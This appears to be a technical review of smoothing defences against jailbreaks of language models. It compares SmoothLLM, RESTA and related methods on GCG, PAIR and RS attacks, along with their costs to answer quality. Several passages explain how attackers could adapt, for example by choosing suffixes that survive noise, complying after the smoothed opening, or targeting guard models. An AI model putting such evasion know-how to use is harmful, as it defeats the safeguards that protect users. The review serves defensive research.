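The assumption of equal error rates matters even more. Suppose a judge never flags a harmless answer but misses 20% of harmful ones. If 55% of the answers are harmful, the judge labels 56% harmless, made up of the 45% that are harmless and 11% that are harmful. A large enough sample would then certify the majority as harmless when most answers are harmful, even though only 11% of the judge's labels are wrong, far below one half. A judge could plausibly make such errors if, for example, harmful answers use indirect language.

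The certificate for the judge's verdict needs no assumption about errors, because the proof holds for any function that the model and judge together compute, but the verdict may still be wrong.

This approach also certifies only the majority. If p is 0.9, one noisy input in ten still leads to a harmful answer, so the operator must return an answer from the majority group instead of a random one. Seferis and colleagues tested only noise in images. They suggest adding Gaussian noise to text embeddings in the same way, but the certified radius would again be small compared with the distance between tokens. They call finding suitable noise for text itself an open problem.

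### SmoothLLM's guarantee

The SmoothLLM guarantee is stated in terms of the number of changed characters, so it avoids the problem of distances between embeddings. But it relies on an assumption about the attack, whereas the Gaussian certificate holds for any attack within its radius.

Robey and colleagues consider a harmful request followed by a hostile suffix. They call the suffix k-unstable if the attack fails whenever at least k of the suffix's characters change, and succeeds whenever fewer do. Suppose the whole prompt has m characters, the suffix has s, and SmoothLLM picks M characters at random to replace. The probability that exactly i of them fall in the suffix is

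C(s, i) × C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M).

The published formula has C(M, i) instead of C(s, i), which must be a mistake because the probabilities then do not add up to 1. A replacement can also match the original character, with a 1% chance if the alphabet has 100 characters. Adding up the probabilities of all the cases in which at least k suffix characters actually change gives the probability that the attack fails in one copy. The majority vote then raises this probability if it is above one half and lowers it if it is below.

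In Robey and colleagues' attacks on Llama-2, the average prompt had 168 characters and the average suffix had 95. Changing 10% of the prompt replaces 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. By the corrected formula, if k is 5, one copy breaks the attack 99.1% of the time and ten copies stop it almost always. If k is 8, those rates are 78% and 99.0%.

At a 5% replacement rate, SmoothLLM replaces only eight characters. If k is 8, the attack fails only when all eight replacements fall in the suffix and differ from the original characters. This happens in less than 1% of copies, so the vote almost never stops the attack. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on k, which the operator does not know in advance and the attacker can try to increase.

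The proof also does not account for changes to the request itself. The definition of k-unstable covers only changes to the suffix, but SmoothLLM alters characters throughout the prompt. Damaging the request may help the defence by making it unreadable, or it may help the attacker if the model no longer recognises the request as harmful. The guarantee also does not cover PAIR, whose prompts have no separate suffix.

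### Allowing for attacks that sometimes survive

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attacks really stop working after a fixed number of character changes. They ran GCG and PAIR prompts on 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and Vicuna, and found that success fell gradually and did not reach zero. For GCG on Llama-2 with randomly placed replacements, they fitted the curve

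success rate ≈ 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

where k is the number of changed characters.

They therefore replace the strict assumption with a weaker one, that the attack still succeeds with probability at most ε after at least k changes. Here ε describes the attack and not the judge. The probability that one copy stops the attack is then at least (1 − ε) times the probability that at least k changes fall in the suffix. Setting ε to zero gives essentially the original guarantee.

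In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an organisation wants to stop at least 95% of GCG attacks on Llama-2 and accepts an ε of 0.05. The fitted curve drops below 5% at six changes, so k is 6. If a 240-character prompt has a 100-character suffix and 10% of characters are changed, one copy has at least a 92.9% chance of stopping the attack. They recommend ten copies, but by their formula two are enough to meet the 95% target, because the attack would have to survive in both. Two copies give a 99.5% chance, and ten give more than 99.99%.

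When SmoothLLM replaces a continuous block of characters instead, the fitted curve for the attack success rate on Llama-2 levels off at 4.3%, so no number of changes would satisfy an ε of 0.04. Even ten changes leave a success rate of about 10%.

The fitted curve also does not directly support the guarantee, because it is an average over many attacks and the formula needs a value of ε for each suffix. Suppose 5% of suffixes survive any change and the other 95% always break. The average success rate is still 5%, but extra copies do nothing against the resistant suffixes, so SmoothLLM stops about 95% of attacks instead of 99.99%. An attacker who can test suffixes would look for the resistant ones. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume the attacker does not adapt to the defence in this way, and caution that the fitted curves may not hold for other models or attacks.

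## How much more robust does smoothing make a model?

In tests by Hase and colleagues, smoothing cut the success rate of one automated attack on Vicuna-13B from 94% to as little as 2%, but 30–50% of the prompts from two other attacks still worked. There is less evidence on whether smoothing makes ordinary answers steadier, and the random noise can itself make them vary.

### The attack tests

Hase and colleagues took their prompts from *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark that stores prompts from earlier attacks so that researchers can test defences on the same set. For Vicuna-13B they used 100 GCG prompts, 82 PAIR prompts and 100 RS prompts. For Llama-2-7B they used only 100 RS prompts. The stored GCG and PAIR prompts succeed against that model 3% and 0% of the time, so a defence could hardly lower those rates.

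Every RESTA test used ten noisy copies and smoothed the first 20 tokens. Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged the answers. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model and attack | No defence | SmoothLLM | Character noise with token vote | RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, GCG | 94 (88–97) | 7 (3–14) | 44 (35–54) | 9 (5–16) at σ = 0.8; 2 (1–7) at σ = 1.0 |
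| Vicuna, PAIR | 84.1 (75–90) | 65.8 (55–75) | 63.4 (53–73) | 50 (39–61) at σ = 0.4; 30.4 (22–41) at σ = 1.0 |
| Vicuna, RS | 96 (90–98) | 68 (58–76) | 73 (64–81) | 44 (35–54) |
| Llama-2, RS | 69 (59–77) | 0 (0–4) | 0 (0–4) | 0 (0–4) |

RESTA used hard noise against GCG and PAIR, soft noise against RS on Vicuna, and orthogonal noise against RS on Llama-2. SmoothLLM used its default settings, which make ten copies of the prompt and swap 10% of the characters in each. Hase and colleagues took its two RS results from *JailbreakBench* instead of running those tests themselves. The fourth column shows their hybrid, which changes characters but votes on each of the first 20 tokens.

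Hard noise at σ = 1.0 is the only RESTA setting that the table lists for more than one attack. Under it, 2% of GCG prompts and 30.4% of PAIR prompts still worked. Together, these two figures are more useful to an operator who doesn't know which attack to expect, because the other entries come from settings that suited a particular attack.

### How certain are the differences?

The intervals use Wilson's formula, which Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, also use for attack success rates. If a share p of n prompts succeed, the interval is

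[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. A simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), would give zero successes in 100 an interval of zero width, as if the defence could never fail. Wilson's formula gives 0–3.7%, so the perfect result on Llama-2 is compatible with one success in about 27 prompts.

In every row, RESTA's improvement over no defence is far too large to be chance. Its advantage over SmoothLLM is less consistent. Against GCG, the intervals for the two methods overlap heavily, and RESTA's main benefit is that it did less harm to ordinary answers. Against PAIR at σ = 0.4, RESTA's rate is 16 percentage points lower. If the two methods were equally good, a gap that large would arise about 4% of the time, and more often after allowing for the best setting being chosen once the results were known. At σ = 1.0 the gap is 35 points, which is too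 large to plausibly be chance.

The hybrid gives a cleaner test of embedding noise because it combines the copies the same way RESTA does. RESTA at σ = 0.8 and the hybrid both scored 31.4% on instruction following, but GCG succeeded 9% of the time against RESTA and 44% against the hybrid. Embedding noise therefore gave much more protection for the same loss in instruction following. RESTA also did clearly better against RS. Against PAIR at σ = 0.4, its lead was 13 points, which could be chance.

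The gap between SmoothLLM and the hybrid on GCG is harder to explain, since both change characters. SmoothLLM changed 10% of them at scattered positions, while the hybrid replaced a continuous block of 8%. SmoothLLM also wrote each whole answer from an altered prompt, while the hybrid returned to the original prompt after 20 tokens. Some of the hybrid's 44% may therefore come from attacks that resumed after the smoothed opening. Hase and colleagues always kept the opening at 20 tokens, so we can't tell from their results how much each difference contributed to the gap.

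### What the intervals leave out

The intervals cover only the uncertainty from sampling prompts. Differences in judging and set-up can matter more. In the stored records, 80 of the 100 GCG prompts and 89 of the 100 RS prompts are marked as successful against Vicuna, and 90 RS prompts are marked as successful against Llama-2. Hase and colleagues measured 94%, 96% and 69%, respectively, in their own undefended runs. Their Llama-2 rate was 21 points lower before they added any noise, perhaps because the judge, the chat template or the length of the answers differed.

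SmoothLLM's results also vary between studies. Robey and colleagues tested it on four models, using the harmful requests from the same benchmark and changing 5% of the characters. PAIR succeeded between 1% and 47% of the time, and GCG between 1% and 3%. Hase and colleagues measured a higher rate for PAIR, 65.8%, so their comparison may understate how well SmoothLLM works.

The prompts are not fully independent either. RS prompts are built around one hand-written template, so noise that breaks the template may make them all fail. This could explain why every defence stopped all of them on Llama-2. Testing a hundred such prompts may reveal little more about other attacks than testing a handful would.

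A single rate per setting also cannot show whether the same few prompts always get through or every prompt sometimes does. Resending a prompt to get a new draw of noise would help an attacker only in the second case.

The low rates may partly reflect irrelevant answers or gibberish, which the judge would presumably have marked as safe. Such answers are more likely at σ = 1.0, where ordinary instruction following declined most. Separate counts of refusals, irrelevant answers and gibberish would show how much of the improvement came from the model's own safety training.

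### Would a cheaper defence do as well?

A perplexity filter rejects any prompt that is too unpredictable to a language model. Hase and colleagues found that such a filter could catch all the GCG prompts while rejecting fewer than 1% of the harmless prompts from AlpacaEval and IFEval. The filter needs only one pass over the prompt, and it leaves the answers to accepted prompts unchanged. RESTA's largest gain is therefore against GCG, an attack that this simpler filter can stop with less computation.

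The perplexity filter did not work against PAIR or RS. Any threshold strict enough to catch most of those prompts rejected a similar or larger share of harmless ones. Hase and colleagues also mention an attack, BEAST, that aims for low perplexity from the start. The case for smoothing therefore depends mainly on how well it stops attacks that read more like ordinary text, and RESTA's results were weaker against those.

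A separate safety model may stop more of those attacks. Hase and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to flag harmful content, on the stored prompts and answers. It flagged 79 of the 80 successful GCG attacks on Vicuna, 55 of the 69 successful PAIR attacks, and every successful RS attack on both models. If a chatbot had withheld the flagged answers, 14 of the 82 PAIR prompts (17%) would still have succeeded. That is fewer than with either RESTA setting, although the two tests used different judges.

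Llama Guard also flagged 36 of the 54 attacks recorded as failures, a false positive rate that Hase and colleagues describe as quite high. But those prompts still contained harmful requests, so an operator would lose little by blocking them. A better measure would be how often the model flags ordinary requests, but this test included none. Hase and colleagues also point out that attackers can target the guard model as well as the chatbot, and suggest using several defences together.

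### Attackers who adapt, and newer models

All the prompts in these tests were written before RESTA existed, so none were designed to defeat it. An attacker who knew about the defence could keep only prompts that still worked under many draws of noise, or look for prompts that make the model comply after the smoothed opening. The tests therefore show that smoothing disrupts existing attacks, but they don't show whether it would resist an attacker who adapts to it.

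Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B both date from 2023. In *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) included RESTA in a comparison of defences that also used the newer Qwen2.5-7B. They report that their own method reduced attack success more than any existing defence they tried, and that it remained effective against attacks adapted to it.

Lin and colleagues' method also uses embedding noise, but it searches for noise that makes the model refuse. If the search succeeds within a fixed number of attempts, the system rejects the prompt. In preliminary experiments, they varied the strength of the noise from −30 to 30 in steps of 0.05, about 1,200 values. They always found noise that turned a successful jailbreak into a refusal, but found none that made the model refuse a harmless prompt.

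This supports the basic idea behind smoothing, that a working jailbreak is often fragile. But more noise does not reliably make a model more likely to refuse. Refusals and unaffected answers alternated as the noise strength changed, and gibberish became common above a strength of about 20. Lin and colleagues had expected weak noise to do nothing, moderate noise to cause refusals and strong noise to cause gibberish.

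When the model refuses only a minority of a prompt's noisy copies, rejecting the prompt after any refusal catches more attacks than a majority vote. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of refusing each noisy copy of a jailbreak prompt, and otherwise complies with the same opening word every time. With ten copies, refusals would win an outright majority only 0.6% of the time, but the single-refusal rule would catch the attack 89% of the time. The rule would also reject some harmless prompts. If each copy of a harmless prompt had a 1% chance of being refused, the rule would reject the prompt almost 10% of the time.

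Pratap and colleagues tested six defences, including SmoothLLM, against fluent jailbreaks on six newer open models and found that none gave consistent protection. A May 2025 paper by Shahani and colleagues found that noise inside a model can weaken its refusals (cited in Khalid, Shapsough and Zualkernan, 2026, *Noise Steering for Controlled Text Generation*).

### Smoothing images instead of text

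*SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar defence to models that answer questions about images. It adds Gaussian noise to the image but leaves the text alone, because changing the text severely reduced performance. The model answers the question once for the original image and once for each of nine noisy versions. A small language model, RoBERTa, then turns each answer into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into two groups. The system returns the answer closest to the centre of the larger group.

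The researchers paired harmful requests from seven categories with an image designed to make the model comply, and used an earlier version of Llama Guard as the judge. Smoothing lowered the average attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 41% to 24%. The rate fell from 51% to 17% for requests about fraud, but only from 54% to 46% for sexual content. On the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average fell from 3.5% to 1.8%, but the attack hardly worked on that model even without smoothing.

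Choosing the larger group helps only if the noise has removed the attack's effect from most of the images. In Su and colleagues' test on a subset of the prompts, the attack's success rate fell from 59% without noise to 31% at σ = 0.10 and 26% at σ = 0.30, and more noise did not consistently lower it further. They did not compare the full method with a single noisy image, so it is unclear how much the clustering adds.

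Smoothing also protects images more easily than text. The image attack depended on fine details of pixel values, which Gaussian noise disrupts. A PAIR prompt is fluent text with no such fine details to disrupt.

### Does averaging make ordinary answers steadier?

Harmless changes to a prompt can greatly affect a model's answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, cite earlier findings that minor formatting changes can shift accuracy by up to 76%, and that reordering the examples in a prompt moved accuracy between 54% and 93%. Averaging over noisy copies of the prompt might reduce this sensitivity, because the result would depend less on the exact position of the prompt's embeddings.

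In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much noise changes token probabilities in ordinary reasoning. They added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.001 to the embeddings of a question and its finished answer, then recomputed the probability of every token in the answer. They repeated this 20 times and calculated how much the logarithm of each probability varied.

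Noise hardly changed the probabilities of most tokens. In one puzzle about footballers swapping positions, the probability that a sentence would begin with "At" went from 25.2% to 24.8%. The model was unsure of that word only because "After" and "Now" would have worked equally well. A few tokens were much more sensitive. Earlier in the same answer, the model wrongly placed a player at "left" midfield. Noise reduced the probability of "left" from 77% to 70% and raised that of the correct word, "right", from 22% to 30%.

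Wen and colleagues also derive how often such drops should occur. For very small noise, the change in a token's log-probability is approximately Gaussian. If its standard deviation is s, the log-probability falls by at least c with probability Φ(−c/s). The drop for "left" corresponds to c = 0.105. If s were 0.1, the log-probability would fall by at least that much in about 15% of noisy copies. Averaging the log-probabilities of ten independent copies would reduce s to 0.032 and the probability of such a drop to about 0.05%.

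Averaging can thus remove most of the variation that small noise causes, but that noise is there only because the operator added it. Without smoothing, greedy decoding gives the same answer to the same prompt every time, apart from rounding differences. A smoothed model that uses new noise for every request can give different answers. If each copy picks one of two tokens with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, two ten-copy votes on the same prompt will give different results about 39% of the time. At probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this falls to about 0.2%.

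Reusing the same noise for the same prompt would restore repeatability, but it would not settle close votes between different versions of a prompt.

Steadier answers are not necessarily more accurate. In the football example, "left" is still well ahead after the noise, so both a vote and an average would probably keep the mistake. However, Wen and colleagues found that sensitive tokens often mark places where reasoning goes wrong. They ranked the steps of faulty answers by their sensitivity to random noise, using three models on mathematics and logic problems. The first wrong step was among the most sensitive 10% in 28–40% of answers, depending on the model and task. When steps were ranked by their least probable token instead, the first wrong step was in the top 10% in only 15–27% of answers. On harder science questions with two newer models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-27B, the figures for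 noise sensitivity were 26% and 29%.

Smoothing is therefore likely to matter most where the reasoning is already fragile. It could correct an error there or introduce one, depending on which token the noisy copies produce when combined. The noise in these experiments was only a tenth of the lowest isotropic level that Hase and colleagues tested against attacks, so noise at the levels used for defence may affect many more tokens.

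### Noise as a source of variety

Some researchers use embedding noise for the opposite purpose, to get more varied answers from one prompt. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, added it only to the embeddings of special tokens, which mark the structure of a prompt. They generated 30 stories per prompt and measured variety as 100% minus the average similarity between stories. In two models that had not been trained with noise, variety rose by 2.5 to 7.8 percentage points, and quality fell somewhat.

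Each noisy run therefore tends to produce a different response, even if every word of the request is intact. Xu and colleagues kept these responses separate, while a smoothed model has to choose a single token at each step. In open-ended writing, many openings are acceptable, and none may get many votes from the noisy copies. The first few votes could then be close, and their results could depend heavily on the random noise.

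Khalid and colleagues found that the effect of noise varied widely between models. They had five small models write 50 short Arabic stories each, and added noise to the embedding of each token the model had just written, reducing it gradually as the story went on. The share of stories that collapsed into repetition or nonsense was 0% for AceGPT, 2% for Jais, 22% for both ALLaM and Fanar, and 100% for Phi-4-mini. Adding noise to the output of later layers instead of the embeddings caused no collapses in any model.

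RESTA adds noise to the prompt but not to the tokens it generates, so these rates do not apply to it directly. They do suggest that an operator would have to choose the noise level separately for each model. Combining ten copies cannot recover a sensible answer if every copy produces nonsense.

### How could one measure stability?

Liu and colleagues propose a measure of how much disturbance a prediction can withstand. It applies to the vector that the network produces just before it computes the logits, rather than to the input embeddings. Let oᵢ be the probability of token i, wᵢ the vector of weights that produces its logit, and μ the average of these vectors weighted by probability. Their bound is

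δ = ε / √(Σ oᵢ²‖wᵢ − μ‖²),

where ε is the largest acceptable change in the probabilities, measured as the straight-line distance between the old and new distributions. The square root measures how strongly the probabilities respond to a small disturbance, so a larger δ means they are harder to change.

δ can be large even when the top token is easy to change. Suppose all the vectors wᵢ are equally far apart. If 100 tokens each have a probability of 1%, δ is about five times as large as when two tokens have 50% each, yet in both cases a tiny change can put a different token ahead. Across 309 varied prompts, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between δ and how evenly the probability was spread. Among 360 confident predictions, they found a correlation of 0.62 between δ and the top token's lead over the runner-up. δ is therefore a better guide to how hard the top token is to change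 for confident predictions than for close votes, where smoothing matters most.

A more direct test would check whether a smoothed model's answers stay the same when a user harmlessly rewords an ordinary request. None of the studies discussed here measures this. Rewording a prompt replaces whole tokens, which moves the embeddings much further than the proofs for smoothed models cover, so only measurement can show whether averaging helps. The test would give the base model and the smoothed model the same paraphrased questions, repeat each one with new noise, and record how often the answers agree and how often they are correct.

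## What does smoothing cost in fluency, accuracy and instruction following?

Hase and colleagues found that light embedding noise had little measurable effect on Vicuna-13B's ordinary answers, but the noise levels that stopped most attacks made the model much worse at following precise instructions. They measured answer quality only with AlpacaEval and IFEval. The evidence on fluency, reasoning and wrongly refused requests comes from character noise or from single noisy copies.

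### Scores for Vicuna and Llama-2

The table gives the scores for Vicuna-13B in per cent. The relative loss is the drop as a share of the undefended score.

| Method | AlpacaEval | Relative loss | IFEval | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 61.5 | – | 47.0 | – |
| RESTA, hard noise, σ = 0.4 | 60.5 | 2% | 44.4 | 6% |
| RESTA, hard noise, σ = 0.8 | 57.7 | 6% | 31.4 | 33% |
| RESTA, hard noise, σ = 1.0 | 50.3 | 18% | 27.5 | 41% |
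| RESTA, soft noise, σ = 1.5 | 59.2 | 4% | 34.8 | 26% |
| Token vote, 8% of characters replaced in a block | 47.5 | 23% | 31.4 | 33% |
| Token vote, 6% of characters inserted | 46.1 | 25% | 32.3 | 31% |
| Token vote, 8% of characters inserted | 41.5 | 33% | 29.0 | 38% |
| SmoothLLM, 10% of characters swapped | 27.8 | 55% | 24.0 | 49% |

The reference answers for AlpacaEval also came from Vicuna-13B, so a score near 50% means the judge rated the smoothed model's answers about equal to the reference answers.

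The losses at σ = 0.4 could be due to chance. IFEval fell by 2.6 percentage points, and a score near 47% on its 541 prompts has a standard error of about 2.1 points. Even at σ = 0.8, the 3.8-point drop on AlpacaEval is only about one and a half standard errors of the difference, but the 15.6-point drop on IFEval is more than five.

Instruction following therefore fell much faster than judged preference under embedding noise. The gap remains when the scores are converted from percentages to odds. At σ = 0.8, the ratio of wins to losses on AlpacaEval fell by 15%, while the ratio of passes to failures on IFEval fell by 48%.

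The differences were smaller on Llama-2-7B, and chance could explain all of them. Without a defence, the model scored 51% on AlpacaEval and 38.3% on IFEval. RESTA with orthogonal noise at σ = 0.05 scored 48.9% and 36.8%, while the token vote with 2% of characters swapped scored 50.5% and 34.2%. Hase and colleagues give no quality scores for SmoothLLM on this model.

### Why does instruction following fall faster?

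Hase and colleagues do not explain the gap, so the explanations here are conjectures. The most likely one is that an answer passes an IFEval prompt only if it obeys every instruction, and the opening alone can break some of them. Suppose a user asks for an answer without commas. If the noise obscures this request in most copies of the prompt, the majority vote may select an opening such as "Certainly, here is a summary". The base model then sees the clean prompt and can avoid commas from token 21 onwards, but it can't delete the comma in the opening. The opening can also break a request for an answer entirely in lowercase or in another language. The loose score disregards such a failure only if it is confined to the first line.

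An AlpacaEval judge, by contrast, compares whole answers, and a slightly odd opening may matter little if several good paragraphs follow.

The wording of the prompts may also play a part, since the topic of a request usually appears in several words, while a formatting rule may depend on one short phrase. With hard noise and an embedding length of 1.08, the chance that the noise reverses at least one token in a five-token phrase is about 2% at σ = 0.4, 37% at 0.8 and 53% at 1.0. This would fit the IFEval scores, which dropped by 13 points between 0.4 and 0.8 but by only about 4 between 0.8 and 1.0.

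Neither explanation accounts for the results with character noise, where the two scores fell by more similar proportions. RESTA at σ = 0.8 and the token vote with 8% of characters replaced had the same IFEval score, but their AlpacaEval scores were 57.7% and 47.5%. Perhaps misspelt prompts more often lead the model to mistake the topic or open with a remark about the errors, and either would lower a judge's opinion of the whole answer.

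### Only the opening was smoothed

RESTA smoothed only the first 20 tokens of each answer, though answers could be up to 2,048 tokens long on AlpacaEval and 1,024 on IFEval. The scores therefore reflect only the effect of smoothing the opening, and smoothing a whole answer would probably reduce quality more.

Smoothing more than 20 tokens could lower the IFEval score much further. At σ = 0.8, smoothing 20 tokens reduced the pass rate to 67% of its undefended level. If each token contributed equally to that loss, each would multiply the pass rate by about 0.98. By this rough calculation, smoothing 100 tokens would leave only 13% of the undefended pass rate, for a score of about 6%. This is probably too pessimistic, because the opening often settles an answer's format and later tokens have more text to guide them. Still, the published scores may not hold when more tokens are smoothed.

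SmoothLLM, which writes the whole answer from an altered prompt, scores 27.8% on AlpacaEval, compared with 41.5–47.5% for character noise with a smoothed opening. This is a second hint that quality falls when more of the answer is written from altered prompts. However, SmoothLLM also changed more characters and returned one randomly chosen answer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

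### What averaging can do for fluency

Hase and colleagues do not report perplexity, but probability theory limits how high it can be if the smoothed model averages the probabilities from noisy copies of the base model. On a given text, the smoothed model's perplexity can be higher than the base model's, but it cannot be higher than the average perplexity of the noisy copies.

The log-loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean log-loss. Let pᵢ be copy i's probability for the correct token, and p̄ the mean over k copies. The claim is that

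−ln p̄ ≤ [−ln p₁ − … − ln pₖ] / k.

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which applies because the graph of the logarithm bends downwards. The graph therefore never rises above its tangent line at p̄:

ln pᵢ ≤ ln p̄ + (pᵢ − p̄)/p̄.

Averaging both sides over the copies makes the last term zero, because differences from a mean sum to zero. The mean of ln pᵢ is therefore at most ln p̄, and reversing the signs gives the claim. Averaging over all the tokens in a text then shows that the smoothed model's perplexity is at most the geometric mean of the copies' perplexities.

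For example, suppose the model assigns the correct token a probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy of the prompt and 0.1 on another. The log-losses are 0.11 and 2.30, with a mean of 1.20. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.5, which has a lower log-loss of 0.69. But if the base model assigned the token a probability of 0.8 on the clean prompt, its log-loss was only 0.22, so the smoothed prediction is still much worse than the prediction without noise.

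The same inequality holds for logit averaging. The geometric means of the copies' probabilities add up to Z, which is at most 1, so dividing by Z never lowers them. The resulting log-loss is the copies' mean log-loss plus ln Z, which is zero or negative. In the earlier example with tokens A, B and C, Z was about 0.72, so the log-loss was 0.33 lower than the copies' mean, whichever token was correct.

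Log-loss doesn't work for a majority vote such as RESTA's. If one treats each token's share of the votes as its probability, any token with no votes has an infinite log-loss. To measure RESTA's fluency, one would have to generate text with it and score that text with a separate model.

### Why the average can still be worse than the clean model

For small noise, one can calculate how much of the damage averaging removes. Xu and colleagues give the expected log-loss of a single noisy copy as approximately

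clean loss + (σ²/2) tr(H),

where tr(H) is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each noisy coordinate. It measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the clean prompt. Doubling a small noise level quadruples the extra loss.

For one token with probability p, this extra loss has two parts:

(σ²/2) ‖∇p‖²/p² − (σ²/2) Δp/p.

Here ∇p is the slope of p with respect to the noisy coordinates, and Δp is the sum of its second derivatives. The first part comes from disagreement between copies and shrinks toward zero as more copies are averaged. Ten copies remove about nine tenths of it. The second part is the change noise makes to the average probability, which extra copies cannot alter. It adds to the loss if the clean prompt lies near a peak in the correct token's probability, as one might expect in a trained model.

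The first part equals s²/2, where s is the standard deviation of the token's log-probability between copies, so averaging helps most where the copies disagree. If s is 0.1, ten copies reduce the log-loss by about 0.0045 compared with a single copy, which lowers perplexity by less than half a per cent. If s is 0.5, they lower perplexity by about 11%.

The approximation assumes small noise. For the much stronger noise in the attack tests, only measurement can show the loss.

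### Perplexity under embedding noise

No published study appears to report perplexity for a language model whose outputs are combined over several noisy copies of the input. The closest measurement uses single noisy copies and comes from *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference*, in which Wong, Ciampi and Sarkar (2026) propose a blockchain whose computers earn rewards by running language models. Their design adds Gaussian noise to prompt embeddings so that nobody can reuse earlier computations. To check whether the noise made the answers worse, they tested GPT-2 on 100 examples from each of four datasets, with three draws of noise.

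On encyclopedia text, GPT-2's perplexity was 44.80 without noise and 44.79 at the lowest noise level. It rose by at most 1.3% across the four noise levels. Accuracy on three multiple-choice tests never fell by more than 0.67 percentage points.

These results provide little evidence about the noise levels used against attacks. Their highest noise level was 40% of the standard deviation of GPT-2's embedding coordinates, which makes the noise about 40% as long as a typical embedding. The weakest isotropic noise that Hase and colleagues tested on Vicuna was about 66% as long as the embedding, and the strongest was about 2.7 times as long.

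The accuracy tests were also insensitive. GPT-2 scored 25% without noise on HellaSwag, which is no better than guessing among the four options, so this test could not show whether noise made it less accurate. Each test also had only 100 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about four or five percentage points.

Stronger noise can seriously damage output quality, according to privacy research that tries to hide a prompt from the company running the model by sending noisy embeddings instead of text. In *Learning Obfuscations Of LLM Embedding Sequences*, Roberts, Mylonakis and colleagues (2025) used plain Gaussian noise as a baseline for their own method. They added it to every embedding of a prompt for Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, and averaged the scores from eight benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and several sets of science and common-sense questions.

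The average score fell by 20 percentage points at a noise level where looking up the nearest token to each noisy vector still recovered the prompt. This supports the earlier inference that a token can remain identifiable in principle while the model can no longer use it properly. The loss stayed at about 20 points as the noise increased further, which suggests that the model was already mostly guessing.

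Roberts and colleagues state the noise in units of differential privacy instead of σ, so its strength is hard to compare with RESTA's. They also used one noisy copy for the whole answer. Voting over ten copies and returning to the clean prompt could both have reduced the loss, but voting would help little if the model guesses on most copies.

The results of other privacy work apply even less well to smoothing. In *Split-and-Denoise*, Mai, Yan and colleagues also add noise to token embeddings, and report results more than 10% better on average than earlier methods with the same level of privacy. But the user receives a numerical representation of the text, removes noise from it and uses it in other tasks, so the results do not measure the fluency of generated text.

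### Long answers

The best evidence on long outputs comes from Xu and colleagues' creative-writing tests. The models wrote stories of about 800 words from 200 prompts, 100 with a story idea and 100 with the opening sentences of a book. Two stronger language models scored each story's quality from 0 to 100.

Adding noise to the prompts of two fine-tuned models trained without noise lowered their scores by 3.2 to 6.5 points, or 7–16%. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 43.7 to 40.5 on story ideas and from 38.9 to 34.7 on book openings. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 41.7 to 35.2 on story ideas and from 37.2 to 33.9 on book openings.

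The noise affected only the special tokens, and noise on the words of the request might do more harm. But each story came from a single noisy copy, and combining copies might have repaired some of the damage. RESTA and similar methods appear to have no published results for long answers smoothed from beginning to end.

### Accuracy on questions and arithmetic

There also appear to be no published results for RESTA on arithmetic, factual questions or computer code. SmoothLLM has been tested more widely. Robey and colleagues measured its accuracy on PIQA (everyday physical tasks), OpenBookQA (elementary science) and ToxiGen (identifying toxic statements). The table shows the results for Vicuna-13B in per cent, using ten copies of each prompt with randomly swapped characters.

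| Benchmark | Guessing | No defence | 2% swapped | 5% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 50 | 77.4 | 69.0 | 66.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 33.1 | 30.2 | 23.2 |
| ToxiGen | 50 | 52.9 | 50.3 | 48.7 |

Undefended Vicuna was barely better than guessing on ToxiGen and only eight points better on OpenBookQA, so its scores could not fall far on either benchmark. Robey and colleagues describe the defended and undefended scores on these two benchmarks as particularly close, but with 5% of characters swapped, Vicuna did no better than guessing on either. On PIQA, it lost about 40% of its advantage over guessing.

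Replacing a continuous block of characters did less harm than scattered swaps. A block damages a few neighbouring words and leaves the rest readable. Llama-2 scored 76.7% on PIQA undefended; with 5% of characters changed, it scored 67.0% with blocks and 62.1% with swaps. Vicuna scored 68.7% with blocks at the same rate.

Llama-2's PIQA score also rose with more copies, from 55.1% with two to 64.3% with 20 when 5% of characters were swapped. Robey and colleagues attribute this to a better estimate of the majority vote. SmoothLLM's usual vote, on whether each response is jailbroken, would not produce this gain, so the benchmark tests presumably used a vote on the answers themselves. If so, ordinary SmoothLLM could score lower than these figures.

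Robey and colleagues found that the instruction-following score fell roughly linearly as the share of changed characters rose. When 20% of characters were changed, the model's responses often described the question as a series of unrelated words and symbols.

Newer models lose accuracy too. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 defences, including SmoothLLM, on open models released in 2024. They used GSM8K, IFEval and three subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy without a defence and with SmoothLLM.

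| Model | GSM8K | IFEval | Mathematics | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81 → 55 | 75 → 65 | 48 → 38 | 53 → 51 | 31 → 31 |
| Mistral-7B | 55 → 44 | 51 → 45 | 26 → 24 | 42 → 41 | 24 → 24 |
| Qwen2-7B | 80 → 72 | 54 → 50 | 56 → 56 | 49 → 48 | 31 → 31 |

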